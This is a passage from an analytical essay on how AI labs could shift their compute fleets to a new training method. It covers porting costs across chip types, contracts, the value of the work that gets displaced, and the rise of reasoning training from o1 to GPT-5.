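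Silent failures of this kind are a particular danger for a new method, because a lab might conclude that the method doesn't work. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues had the agent spread one project over four TPU chips. Training software often limits how far a single batch can move the parameters. The GPU version applied this limit once to a batch of 32 examples, but the TPU version applied it on each chip to 8 examples and then averaged the results. The program finished normally and the agent reported success, although accuracy had dropped from 86.53% to 84.89%. The project's technique was supposed to raise accuracy from 85.6% to 86.5%, so the error more than cancelled the improvement.

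The projects were small enough for one chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the researchers left out those with obvious obstacles. Companies with production systems describe more mixed results. Meta ported 16 GPU kernels to its own chip, MTIA. Many needed only minor changes, but *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that complex kernels may need separate versions for each chip. Google's *TorchTPU* (2026) runs PyTorch programs directly on TPUs. One image model ran 3.8 times as fast once the software compiled the whole program. A language model with 235 billion parameters reached an MFU of 28% on 8,192 chips.

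A port can also pay for itself. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) describes a GPU training recipe that was rewritten for TPUs and finished 1.61 times as fast, at less than half the cost. However, Gemma is Google's own model and probably suits Google's chips better than most models do.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in a Sequoia Capital podcast that labs now shape their models to fit particular hardware. He says that DeepSeek's models suit Nvidia's chips and run badly on TPUs, and that TPUs might be a terrible choice for OpenAI because of the direction its models are taking. He also thinks AI's skill at programming has weakened Nvidia's advantage in software. If he is right, porting code is getting easier, but a lab may still have to change the model itself and then repeat some of the experiments that showed the method worked.

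The best public example of a difficult port is DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese authorities encouraged the company to adopt them in 2025, and it tried to train its next model on them. Persistent technical problems forced it back to Nvidia chips for training, though it kept Huawei's for inference, according to Olcott and Wu (2025), *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*, a Financial Times report based on three people familiar with the matter. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* estimates that a failed run probably delayed that model by months. When V4 came out, Huawei said its whole range of Ascend systems was ready to run it, the South China Morning Post reported. A team led by Huawei later claimed to have done the last stages of training on at least 1,000 Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware, which describes training as the part that Chinese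 firms have had the most trouble moving off Nvidia. Immature software for the Ascend chips may explain some of the difficulty, and a move from GPUs to TPUs would presumably go better.

Even Anthropic still has trouble running Claude on several types of chip. For weeks in August and September 2025, Claude gave some users faulty answers. One cause was a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers, and another was a hidden bug in the TPU compiler that affected one model for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ (2025). Patel says Anthropic trains mostly on TPUs and serves users largely on Trainium and GPUs. If so, it would often have to port its training code and find a suitable network before it could train on its inference chips.

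### Algorithms unlike today's

A method might also differ so much from current AI that no GPU suits it well. Steven Byrnes's post *Foom & Doom 1* is about a sudden jump to superintelligence with very little compute. In the discussion of the post, one reader asked whether the GPUs that scenario relies on would be useful for a completely new architecture, or whether the architecture would need new hardware.

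Most participants who replied were confident that GPUs would be adequate. One argued that they would not be ideal for a new approach but would work well enough after some software research, which people would probably do early, while the approach still looked unimportant. GPUs were originally made for graphics, and people already use them to run many algorithms unrelated to neural networks. Another participant called them a good compromise, less flexible than ordinary processors but more efficient, and more flexible than chips made for a single algorithm. A third agreed that researchers could adapt almost any architecture to GPUs, but thought this might take years if the first version was very inefficient.

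How much it matters that a new method uses GPUs poorly depends on how much compute the method saves. A method that needs a thousandth of the compute but uses GPUs only a tenth as well is still a hundred times as efficient as the old one, but the same loss would cancel a tenfold advantage. The worst case would be an algorithm that has to do long chains of small steps, each depending on the result of the one before, since GPUs get their speed from doing many similar calculations at once. Freeing more GPUs for such an algorithm would not help much.

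Evidence from kernels suggests that moving chips to a method that looks like ordinary training with a few new operations would take weeks of work. Nobody has comparable measurements for a very different method.

### Data, tasks and people

A new job needs data or tasks to train on, as well as chips and code. If the method learns from text that the lab already has, the data may be ready immediately. Reinforcement learning needs training environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring of the model's attempts. For programming tasks, the lab has to prepare software projects and tests, and run them on ordinary processors alongside the GPUs. A lab that already has thousands of suitable environments can reuse them. If the method needs a new kind of task, people or AI systems have to create the tasks and check that a model can't get a high score by cheating.

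Adding chips doesn't shorten the time it takes to collect human feedback. After Llama 3's initial training stage, Meta ran six more rounds of training and collected new human judgments in each, using the latest models. A lab can hire more annotators, but they can't judge a model until it has been trained.

The new job may also not fit in the chips' memory. A method that keeps longer histories or several models in memory at once may need twice the memory per chip, so the lab would have to spread each copy over twice as many chips, which would have to communicate more.

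People who understand the new method are probably the scarcest resource. Engineers know what normal progress looks like in an established run, but when a run using a new method goes wrong, they have to work out whether the cause is the idea, the code or a faulty chip. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, and some of those investigations took several days. During the first weeks of a new method, every other team would also want help from the few researchers who could recognize such an error.

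### Contracts and customers

A lab that reserves cloud capacity agrees to pay for chips over a fixed period, whether or not it uses them. It can generally switch them to a different job without asking the cloud company. But the contract fixes the type of chip and its location, which limits the jobs the lab can run there. Anthropic uses a mix of chip types from many providers, according to Converge Digest. Amazon's largest campus for Anthropic will hold just under a million Trainium2 chips, according to SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm. If Anthropic developed a method on TPUs, it couldn't run that method on the Trainium2 chips until someone had ported the code.

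Promises to customers restrict the inference chips more directly. A lab that shuts down a model without notice may owe refunds and will probably lose customers. After the faults in 2025, Anthropic also made a public promise, quoted in Willison (2025): "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." It would break that promise if it quietly switched users to a model that needs less compute to free chips for research. It can still lower usage limits or restrict free access, but by an outside estimate free use took at most about 7% of its compute in the first half of 2026.

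If a lab has leased chips to another company, it must wait out the notice period to get them back, such as the 90 days in SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic. Paying the tenant to leave early may shorten the wait, but a tenant that is also short of compute may refuse any reasonable offer.

### How long each step takes

Many of these steps can overlap, because engineers can write code, build environments and negotiate with customers while the old run continues. The invented lab's 30 days seem a fair guess for a method that resembles existing training and uses the same chips in the same building. If the engineers needed 90 days instead, the 2,000 spare chips would do 180,000 chip-days of work in that time, and the system would be ready on about day 157 instead of day 100. The durations in the table below are rough estimates unless marked as measured or set by contract.

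| Step | Rough duration | Does money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Save a checkpoint and stop the old run | Minutes | Hardly, since it is already short |
| Restart a job that already works | Up to 10 minutes at about 100,000 GPUs (measured) | Yes, through spare machines and better software |
| Test and regroup the chips for a new job | Hours to days | Somewhat |
| Tune new code on a familiar chip type | Days to several weeks | Partly, through more engineers and AI coding agents |
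| Port a small project to another chip type | About 2 hours of agent time (measured median) | Yes, but somebody still has to check the result |
| Port a frontier training run to another chip type | Weeks to many months | Partly |
| Connect scattered chips for one large run | Months, and impractical over long distances | Partly |
| Prepare data and training environments | None if they exist, otherwise weeks to months | Yes, except where each round needs the latest model |
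| Train staff in the new method | Weeks | Only a little |
| Free chips that serve paying customers | Days for lower limits, weeks or months to end a service | Often, through compensation |
| Recover chips leased to another company | 90 days in SpaceX's case (contract) | Only if the tenant agrees |

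## What the displaced work was worth

A lab that can move its chips still has to decide how many to move. Giving a new method more chips ends the run sooner, but the lab has to stop more valuable work. A simple model gives rough estimates of the run's length and the value of the stopped work.

### How long the run takes

Suppose a run needs F calculations and gets a share s of a fleet of C chips. Each chip has a peak speed of p calculations a second, and the run's MFU is u. The time in seconds is

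T = F ÷ (s × C × p × u)

We can set C to 1.743 million H100-equivalents, the latest estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the H800, which is the same as the H100's, and their highest MFU for pretraining is 35%. We set F to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times common estimates for GPT-4. The run then takes about 829,000 seconds, or 9.6 days, on the whole fleet and 96 days on a tenth of it.

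| MFU | Whole fleet | A tenth of the fleet | Chip-hours | Rent at $1.50–$3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 9.6 days | 96 days | 401 million | $0.6–1.2 billion |
| 15% | 22 days | 224 days | 936 million | $1.4–2.8 billion |
| 10% | 34 days | 336 days | 1,404 million | $2.1–4.2 billion |

An MFU of 15% is the low end of Denain and Wu's range for pretraining, and 10% is plausible for reinforcement learning.

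The fleet's size is uncertain too. At 35% MFU, the run would take 77 to 134 days on a tenth of the fleet, based on the 90% interval for C. If OpenAI's fleet kept quadrupling every year, it was about three times as large by October 2026, and a tenth of it could finish the run in about a month.

The formula also mixes two measures of speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) bases H100-equivalents on peak speed with 8-bit numbers, whereas p is the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise and slower to process. The error is small as long as the other chips in the fleet are also about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, as the H100 is. A run that used 8-bit numbers would be quicker. At the speed of 1.513 × 10^15 that Denain and Wu assume for one such model, and with the same MFU, a tenth of the fleet would need 63 days.

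A tenth of the fleet is 174,000 H100-equivalents, or about 70,000 chips each 2.5 times as fast as an H100. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for Astra, so it has experience with runs of roughly this size. The whole-fleet times are best read as lower limits, because the fleet's chips are spread across sites and of different types, and a single pretraining run could hardly use them all.

The run needs 401 million chip-hours at 35% MFU whatever share of the lab's chips it uses, because ten times as many chips finish in a tenth of the time. Renting that much compute would cost 1% to 2% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. If rent were the only cost, getting the result in 10 days would cost the same as getting it in 96.

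### Why the rent understates the cost

A lab usually has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them, so the loss from moving them is whatever the old work would have produced. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon, for example, require minimum payments regardless of use.

Rental prices give a lower limit for that value, since a company that pays $2 an hour for a chip presumably expects at least $2 of benefit from each hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. 401 million chip-hours would cost about $680 million at the October price and $940 million at the March price. On-demand chips, which customers can return at any time, were sold out, and the companies that had them kept them even as prices rose, so the chips were evidently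 worth more to them than the going rate.

By November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median on-demand price per chip was $5.45 an hour for a group of chips released since 2024 and $1.60 for a group that includes the H100 and some slower chips. For a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100, $5.45 comes to about $2.20 per H100-equivalent-hour. These are advertised prices, and a lab that wanted 100,000 chips at once would probably pay more. Anthropic pays SpaceX around $3 per H100-equivalent-hour.

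Chips that serve paying customers can be worth several times their rent. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion, and each dollar of compute that served paying customers brought in $6.84, up from $1.14 a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing took about a fifth of the 2026 revenue, which leaves roughly $5.50 per dollar of compute. If Anthropic pays an average of $2 per chip-hour, which is a guess, it would lose about $11 for each chip-hour taken from paying customers. Taking the whole run's 401 million chip-hours from them would cost $4.4 billion, more than five times the rent.

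That figure is an average, and Anthropic would cut access for its least profitable users first. Assuming $2 per chip-hour, free access to Claude used up to 320 million chip-hours over the half-year. Cutting it would not reduce revenue at first, although some free users later become paying customers. Paying customers who can't use Claude for two weeks may leave for good, and Anthropic would keep losing revenue from them long after the run had finished.

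A lab might take chips from work worth $11 even when chips rent for $3, because it can't always rent more in time, as Anthropic's shortage of compute shows.

Experiments have no comparable price, but companies reveal something about what experiments are worth when they give up sales to do research. Microsoft described such a tradeoff on an earnings call on January 28, 2026. Keith Weiss, a Morgan Stanley analyst, said investors were worried that capital spending was growing faster than expected while Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, was perhaps growing more slowly. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, replied that Microsoft supplies GPUs first to its own AI products, such as M365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research, and that Azure gets the rest. If Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters, she said, its growth figure "would have been over 40",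 according to Microsoft's transcript (2026).

Azure grew 39%, or 38% without currency effects. Growth of 40% would have meant 0.7% more revenue for the quarter than growth of 39%, or 1.4% more than growth of 38%. These are minimums, because Hood said "over" 40. Some of the GPUs had been running for only part of the six months, so they would have earned more in a full quarter.

Her answer suggests that Microsoft's managers thought GPUs were worth more in research and the Copilots than Azure's customers would pay for them, though she didn't give a price for research. They made this choice although investors were watching Azure's growth closely; Weiss pointed out that the share price was down after hours. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that with supply short, Microsoft didn't want to maximize just one business and looked at the long-term value of all of them. The shortage had not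 ended by July, when Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that new capacity was still "immediately monetized".

Hood also said that customers had already contracted to use many of Microsoft's new GPUs for most of the chips' useful life. Microsoft can't reassign those chips to a new method without breaking a contract.

### Taking the least valuable work first

A lab gives up the least value if it ranks its current work by value per chip-hour and takes chips from the lowest-ranked jobs first. It should stop when another chip-hour on the new method is worth no more than that chip-hour on the next job in the ranking plus the switching cost. OpenAI's closure of Sora roughly fits this rule, though nobody outside the company knows how it valued the alternatives.

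The values below are invented, except for the lowest, which is close to recent rents, and the $11, which comes from the estimate for Anthropic. Half the fleet is used for R&D and half for serving users, as at OpenAI in 2025.

| Current work | Share of fleet | Value per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Low-ranked experiments | 10% | $2 |
| Other experiments and data generation | 30% | $4 |
| Serving free users | 20% | $6 |
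| Serving paying customers | 30% | $11 |
| Training the next flagship model | 10% | $20 |

If the new method gets 40% of the fleet, a quarter of its chips come from work worth $2 an hour and three-quarters from work worth $4. The average is $3.50, so 401 million chip-hours displace work worth $1.4 billion. With only 10% of the fleet, the figure would be $0.8 billion, but the run would take 72 days longer. The lab therefore pays an extra $600 million to save 72 days, or about $8 million a day. The same calculation gives the other rows:

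| Share of fleet for the new method | Run time | Value of displaced work | Cost of each extra day saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 days | $0.8 billion | – |
| 40% | 24 days | $1.4 billion | $8 million |
| 60% | 16 days | $1.7 billion | $42 million |
| 90% | 11 days | $2.6 billion | $167 million |
| 100% | 9.6 days | $3.2 billion | $506 million |

The rent is the same in every row, but the value of the displaced work quadruples. Most of the time saved comes from displacing the less valuable work. Going from 10% of the fleet to 40% saves the lab 72 days, while going from 40% to all of it saves only 14 more and adds about three times as much cost.

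This also shows how to value one more chip-hour for the new method. An extra chip brings the result forward, and it lets all the other chips return to their old work sooner. If getting the result a day earlier is worth V dollars, the value of one more chip-hour is

Average value per chip-hour of the work displaced so far + V ÷ (24 × s × C)

At 40% of the fleet, this is $3.50 plus V divided by 16.7 million. Ignoring switching costs, the lab should take the chips that serve free users, at $6 an hour, only if V is at least $42 million, the figure in the table.

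Switching costs matter more for short jobs. If a chip whose work is worth $4 an hour sits idle for two days of testing, the lab loses $192. That adds 33 cents to the cost of each chip-hour in a 24-day run, but $4 in a two-day experiment, which doubles the cost.

A lab can sometimes free chips without giving up any work. Microsoft increased throughput by 50% on the OpenAI models that power its Copilots, so the same service needs a third fewer chips. Hood said efficiency gains had let Microsoft move some capacity to Azure and earn money from it within the quarter. A lab that has such an improvement ready should use it before displacing any of the work in the table.

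### How a discovery changes the value of old work

The ranking changes when a lab finds a better method. Training the next flagship was worth $20 a chip-hour only while the lab had no cheaper way to get the same model.

If the new method needs 1/m of the compute for the same result, finishing the old run takes less compute than starting over only if less than 1/m of the run remains. With a tenfold gain, the lab should finish the old run only if it is more than 90% done. With a 20% gain, starting over takes 83% of the old run's compute, so the lab should finish any run that is more than 17% done. This comparison leaves out the engineering delay, which favors finishing, and assumes that the lab can't apply the new method to the partly trained model.

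A method with a tenfold gain would therefore push most unfinished flagship runs to the bottom of the ranking. If such a run drops in value from $20 to $2 a chip-hour, the lab can take that run's chips as well as those from the low-ranked experiments. The new run then gets 20% of the fleet and finishes in 48 days instead of 96, while the value of the displaced work stays at $0.8 billion. A method with a 20% gain usually wouldn't get those chips.

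A discovery can also change how a lab should split its compute between training models and running them, because more of one can partly make up for less of the other. A small model trained for longer than usual can match a bigger one and use less compute to run. A lab can also generate many answers from a weaker model and keep the best, which saves training compute but uses more for inference.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* calculates which split between the two uses the least total compute. Suppose a lab uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 calculations) for training and 100 for inference, and ten times as much training would let it do the same job with a tenth of the inference. Switching to 10 zettaFLOP for each would cut the total from 101 to 20.

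More generally, suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β lets the lab divide inference compute by 10^α without any loss of performance. If it starts with T for training and I for inference, and moves a distance t along this exchange, the total is

T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

For a given performance, total compute is lowest where a tiny trade between training and inference leaves the total unchanged. This requires βT = αI, which gives training a share of α ÷ (α + β). If ten times as much training cuts inference by a factor of 10, α equals β and training should get half. If it cuts inference by a factor of 100, α is 2 and β is 1, and training should get two-thirds. In that second case, a lab with 300 zettaFLOP should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. A lab that split the 300 evenly could get the same performance from about 283 zettaFLOP by giving training two-thirds.

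Epoch AI took its evidence on trading training compute for inference compute from a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson. When labs train small models on extra data, up to 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute can save 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute. Under the formula, training's share is then 37%. When a model produces many answers and a program can check them with little compute, six orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace three orders of magnitude of training compute, and training's share is 67%. Epoch AI therefore expected labs to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference.

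OpenAI's 2024 spending loosely fits this, since inference cost three to four times as much as the final training runs of released models. The comparison leaves out experiments, which used most of the company's R&D compute, because the calculation doesn't cover them.

A method that makes training more efficient doesn't change the best split of compute between training and inference, as long as the two still trade off at the same rate. Suppose a lab spends 100 zettaFLOP on each, and multiplying training compute by some factor divides the inference compute it needs by the same factor. If a new method gets ten times as much from each unit of training compute, the lab could match its old model with 10 zettaFLOP of training, for a total of 110. It would do better to spend about 32 on training, equivalent to 316 under the old method, because the extra training would let it run a smaller model that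 needs only 32 for inference. The total would fall to about 63, and the lab would save more than two-thirds of its inference compute even though the new method only improves training. It couldn't use those savings for the training run, however, because the old model has to keep serving users until the new one is ready.

A method that makes inference more useful changes the best split between training and inference. If ten times as much inference could now replace a hundred times as much training, training's best share of compute would fall from a half to a third, and the lab should move 50 of its 300 zettaFLOP from training to inference. The lab would then lose less by displacing old training runs from their chips, while chips set up for inference would be worth keeping.

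These calculations show the direction of a shift better than its size. Each kind of exchange reaches a limit, often after about one order of magnitude, and labs don't know in advance how much their customers will use a model.

### A modest method and a very large one

Suppose a new method would make all of OpenAI's R&D 10% more productive, but only after the lab completes the 401-million-chip-hour run. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 comes to $137 million a day. If half goes to R&D, as in 2025, the 10% gain would be worth about $7 million a day.

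With the invented values, moving from the first row of the table to the second costs $8 million for each day saved. That is slightly more than a day is worth, so the modest method gets only the chips from low-ranked experiments and takes 96 days. It displaces $0.8 billion of work and pays this back about four months after the run ends. If 40% of the fleet had been idle, the lab could have used those chips and finished in 24 days, so full use delays the method by 72 days. An improvement worth $1 million a day would take more than two years to pay back the cost, and managers would probably turn it down.

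Suppose the method makes R&D ten times as productive. The extra research would be worth over $600 million a day at the old price of compute. But the lab presumably does its most promising research first, so ten times as much research is worth less than ten times as much. Say managers value each day at $300 million, which is also an invented figure.

The best choice in the table is then 90% of the fleet, for a run of 11 days. Managers would probably stop at 60%, because shutting out every paying customer for 11 days might lose far more than $11 a chip-hour, and using 60% makes the run only about five days longer. If the flagship run has lost most of its value, they can add its chips and finish in 14 days on 70% of the fleet, without shutting out paying customers. If 40% of the fleet had been idle, the run would have been cheaper but hardly faster, because the lab would want more than 40% anyway.

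Full use of a fleet therefore delays small improvements most and very large ones least. Engineering may delay the large one more than chips do. If the engineering takes 30 days, as in the invented lab, it takes about twice as long as the run.

Both examples assume that managers know what the method is worth, but they won't on the day of the discovery. If they give the tenfold method a 10% chance of working, finishing a day sooner is worth $30 million to them, and they should give it only 40% of the fleet and wait 24 days. If they give it a 2% chance, a day is worth $6 million, and the method should get no more chips than the modest one. They can learn more by running a test at a hundredth of full size, which would take one day on a tenth of the fleet and displace only about $8 million of low-ranked experiments.

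## How reasoning training took over compute, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which popularized the term "reasoning model" for a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI and its competitors already had plenty of other work for their chips, so reasoning training is the clearest recent case of labs adopting a new method when their chips were already fully used. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, although the estimate rests on limited data and the saving varies between benchmarks.

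### How a model learns to reason

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program scored them, mainly on whether the final answer was correct. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's score with the others in its group:

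A = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

It changed the parameters so that attempts with a positive A became more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A lab therefore needs problems its model can solve only some of the time, and it has to find harder ones as the model improves.

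DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, without any examples of good reasoning. During training, the model's attempts grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### The first runs were tiny

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 198 hours on 512 H800s. The finished R1 took another 80 hours on the same number of chips, and preparing examples for it added 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Training the base model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so reasoning training added about 5%. The 147,000 chip-hours leave out earlier tests on a smaller model, which encouraged DeepSeek to try the method at full size.

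OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 could have supplied 147,000 chip-hours in about 22 minutes. Even DeepSeek could have supplied the same amount with little interruption to its other work, because its inference servers had an average surplus of 410 chips in February 2025, enough to provide those hours in 15 days.

Before DeepSeek published these costs, outsiders had guessed higher. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used an estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. According to the same article, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute for reinforcement learning, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. But both were first trained on examples written by other companies' reasoning models, so they provide little evidence of how much compute a lab needs to discover such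 a method itself.

The runs were small partly because small runs worked well. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." Pretraining had also already given the models much of what they needed. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, describes pretraining as giving models knowledge of the world and reinforcement learning as teaching them to reason with it.

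### The decision to back reasoning

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company began developing the idea in earnest in 2021, several years before it released o1-preview. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen says one reason it took so long was that pretraining followed by light further training looked very promising, and people inside the company asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He credits Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, among others, with the conviction to pursue reasoning anyway, but says it still took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind it.

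Chen is describing a gamble that succeeded, and he may make the doubters sound more short-sighted than they were. They had a fair point, because an established method produces better models on a schedule, and each month of work on something else visibly delays the next one. The people who believed in reasoning were very senior, which helped them keep the project going before it had results that would convince everyone else.

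Other labs moved much faster once OpenAI had shown that the method worked. According to McGrew, reasoning spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months. Some of them had probably worked on it already, but their managers no longer had to wonder whether it would work. Chips were probably not the main obstacle in the early years, because DeepSeek had far fewer of them and would otherwise have had more trouble catching up.

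### From o1 to o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1. In a passage of its announcement about scaling up reinforcement learning, OpenAI (2025) reported "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning", but gave no absolute figures. Epoch AI concluded that the tenfold increase in training compute almost certainly refers to reasoning training, not total training. OpenAI's chart starts with a version of o1 that scored around 25% on AIME with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model could hardly have scored that high if this were its total training compute.

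Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), explains why such a large increase was affordable. As an illustration, he supposes that reasoning training added 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3. If it adds a fraction r, the total is 1 + r times the cost of pretraining, and ten times as much reasoning training multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

| Reasoning training before the increase, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute after a tenfold increase |
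|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times as much |

The first tenfold increase in reasoning training compute adds almost nothing to the lab's compute bill, and the second less than doubles it. After that, the lab pays nearly the full price of every increase.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that if compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. It could then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. The timing depends on how much compute the method used at the start. If it began at 1% of a frontier run and grew tenfold every four months while the frontier grew fourfold a year, it would catch up in ten months, or around October 2025 for a lab that started with o1.

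### Grok 4 reaches the scale of pretraining

xAI claimed to have reached that point in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) reports that the company used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times as much compute as before. A chart in the launch video, which Ord reproduces, suggests that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pretraining. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite there but were probably close.

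The chart is a company's own claim, and the split of chip time it implies depends on what the bars measure. If they show equal numbers of calculations for reinforcement learning and pretraining, reinforcement learning would have taken about 70% of the chip time, at a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 10% against 23% for pretraining.

xAI did not get there just by assigning more GPUs. It reports that new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times as compute-efficient. If that gain applied to the whole run, the same result in the same time would otherwise have taken 1.2 million GPUs, far more than xAI had. The company also made what it calls a massive effort to collect data, extending its checkable problems from mostly mathematics and programming to many other subjects.

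### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold from one numbered GPT generation to the next. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI attributes the change to better returns on compute used after pretraining. Until September 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling the compute for later training improved models at least as much as tripling the compute for pretraining.

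In an example with round numbers, Epoch AI describes a lab that used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. The lab could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same spending on later training. Its total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, and it could spend some of the savings on improving the model.

Reasoning training let OpenAI outperform GPT-4.5 with less compute. Applying it to a model of GPT-4.5's size could have produced something better still, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI couldn't do that in time. Reasoning training on a larger model requires more experiments, each of which takes longer and uses more chips. It also requires designing and collecting good problems. OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release soon, especially since Anthropic's models were ahead in programming, so it scaled the method as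 far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's fleet grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million over 2025, so the company had far more compute available even though it used less to train its flagship. Much of the remaining compute probably went into experiments. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, and it cites projections in which OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A new method can therefore use a great deal of a lab's compute before the lab does a large training run with it, because the lab is still learning how to do such a run.

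OpenAI may also have used a smaller model because it is cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI points out that the company could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a small one. Another possibility is that OpenAI had little choice. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* claims that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had problems with pretraining that it has since fixed. If so, OpenAI moved to reasoning partly because pretraining had stalled.

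Epoch AI expected the next generation to return to larger runs once OpenAI had learned to scale the method. OpenAI later used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, which fits this forecast, although the number of GPUs does not measure total compute.

### Reinforcement learning's share in 2026

The most specific figure for 2026 comes from Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which reports that 85% of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The other 15% presumably went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, the later training used almost six times as much compute as the base model, compared with about a twentieth as much for R1.

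The 85% is an upper limit on reinforcement learning's share, since "additional training" can include more ordinary pretraining. Cursor also differs from a frontier lab because it started from a base model that another company had trained and published. It has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and the split for that model may be quite different.

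Research has not yet settled how much compute should shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares about 400 combinations of model size and pretraining length at each compute budget. It finds that more pretraining is the better use of a small budget, but that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the budget grows. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining always gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. The first result extrapolates from fitted curves and the second comes from a simplified mathematical model, so neither offers much guidance for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Labs that use more than half their training compute for reinforcement learning are mostly relying on their own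 unpublished experiments.

Reasoning also used compute outside training. Ord compared two Anthropic models and found that the reasoning model could make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, and that the extra length produced most of the improvement. A lab pays for those extra tokens every time someone uses the model. This may be one reason why inference rose from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to half of its compute in 2025. But OpenAI was also gaining users quickly, and the published figures don't separate the two causes.

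### Testing McGrew's "overhang"

McGrew called 2025 "the year of reasoning". He explained the rapid progress by saying that a new technique often comes with "an overhang of compute, of data, of algorithmic efficiency improvements". He expected progress to slow as labs used up the overhang.

He was right about compute, although the chips were not idle and labs had to divert them from pretraining, experiments and customers. This was easy because reasoning training started with a tiny share of compute. A lab that took chips from its least valuable work first would hardly have noticed the loss when reasoning training used 1% as much compute as pretraining, or even 10%. By the time it needed as many chips as a large pretraining run, the lab had o1 and o3 as evidence of what it would get in return. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold by November 2025, while total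 training cost had at most doubled.

Reasoning training also came at a lucky time, between large pretraining runs. McGrew says that a pretraining run occupies a whole data center for months, and that the next run can't really use the same one because it has to be so much larger. Labs then have to wait years for a new site, and in the meantime they can use the existing one for reasoning training without delaying the next big pretraining run much. McGrew later posted that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up", according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A method that arrived just as a lab was starting a large run on a new site would have displaced something more valuable.

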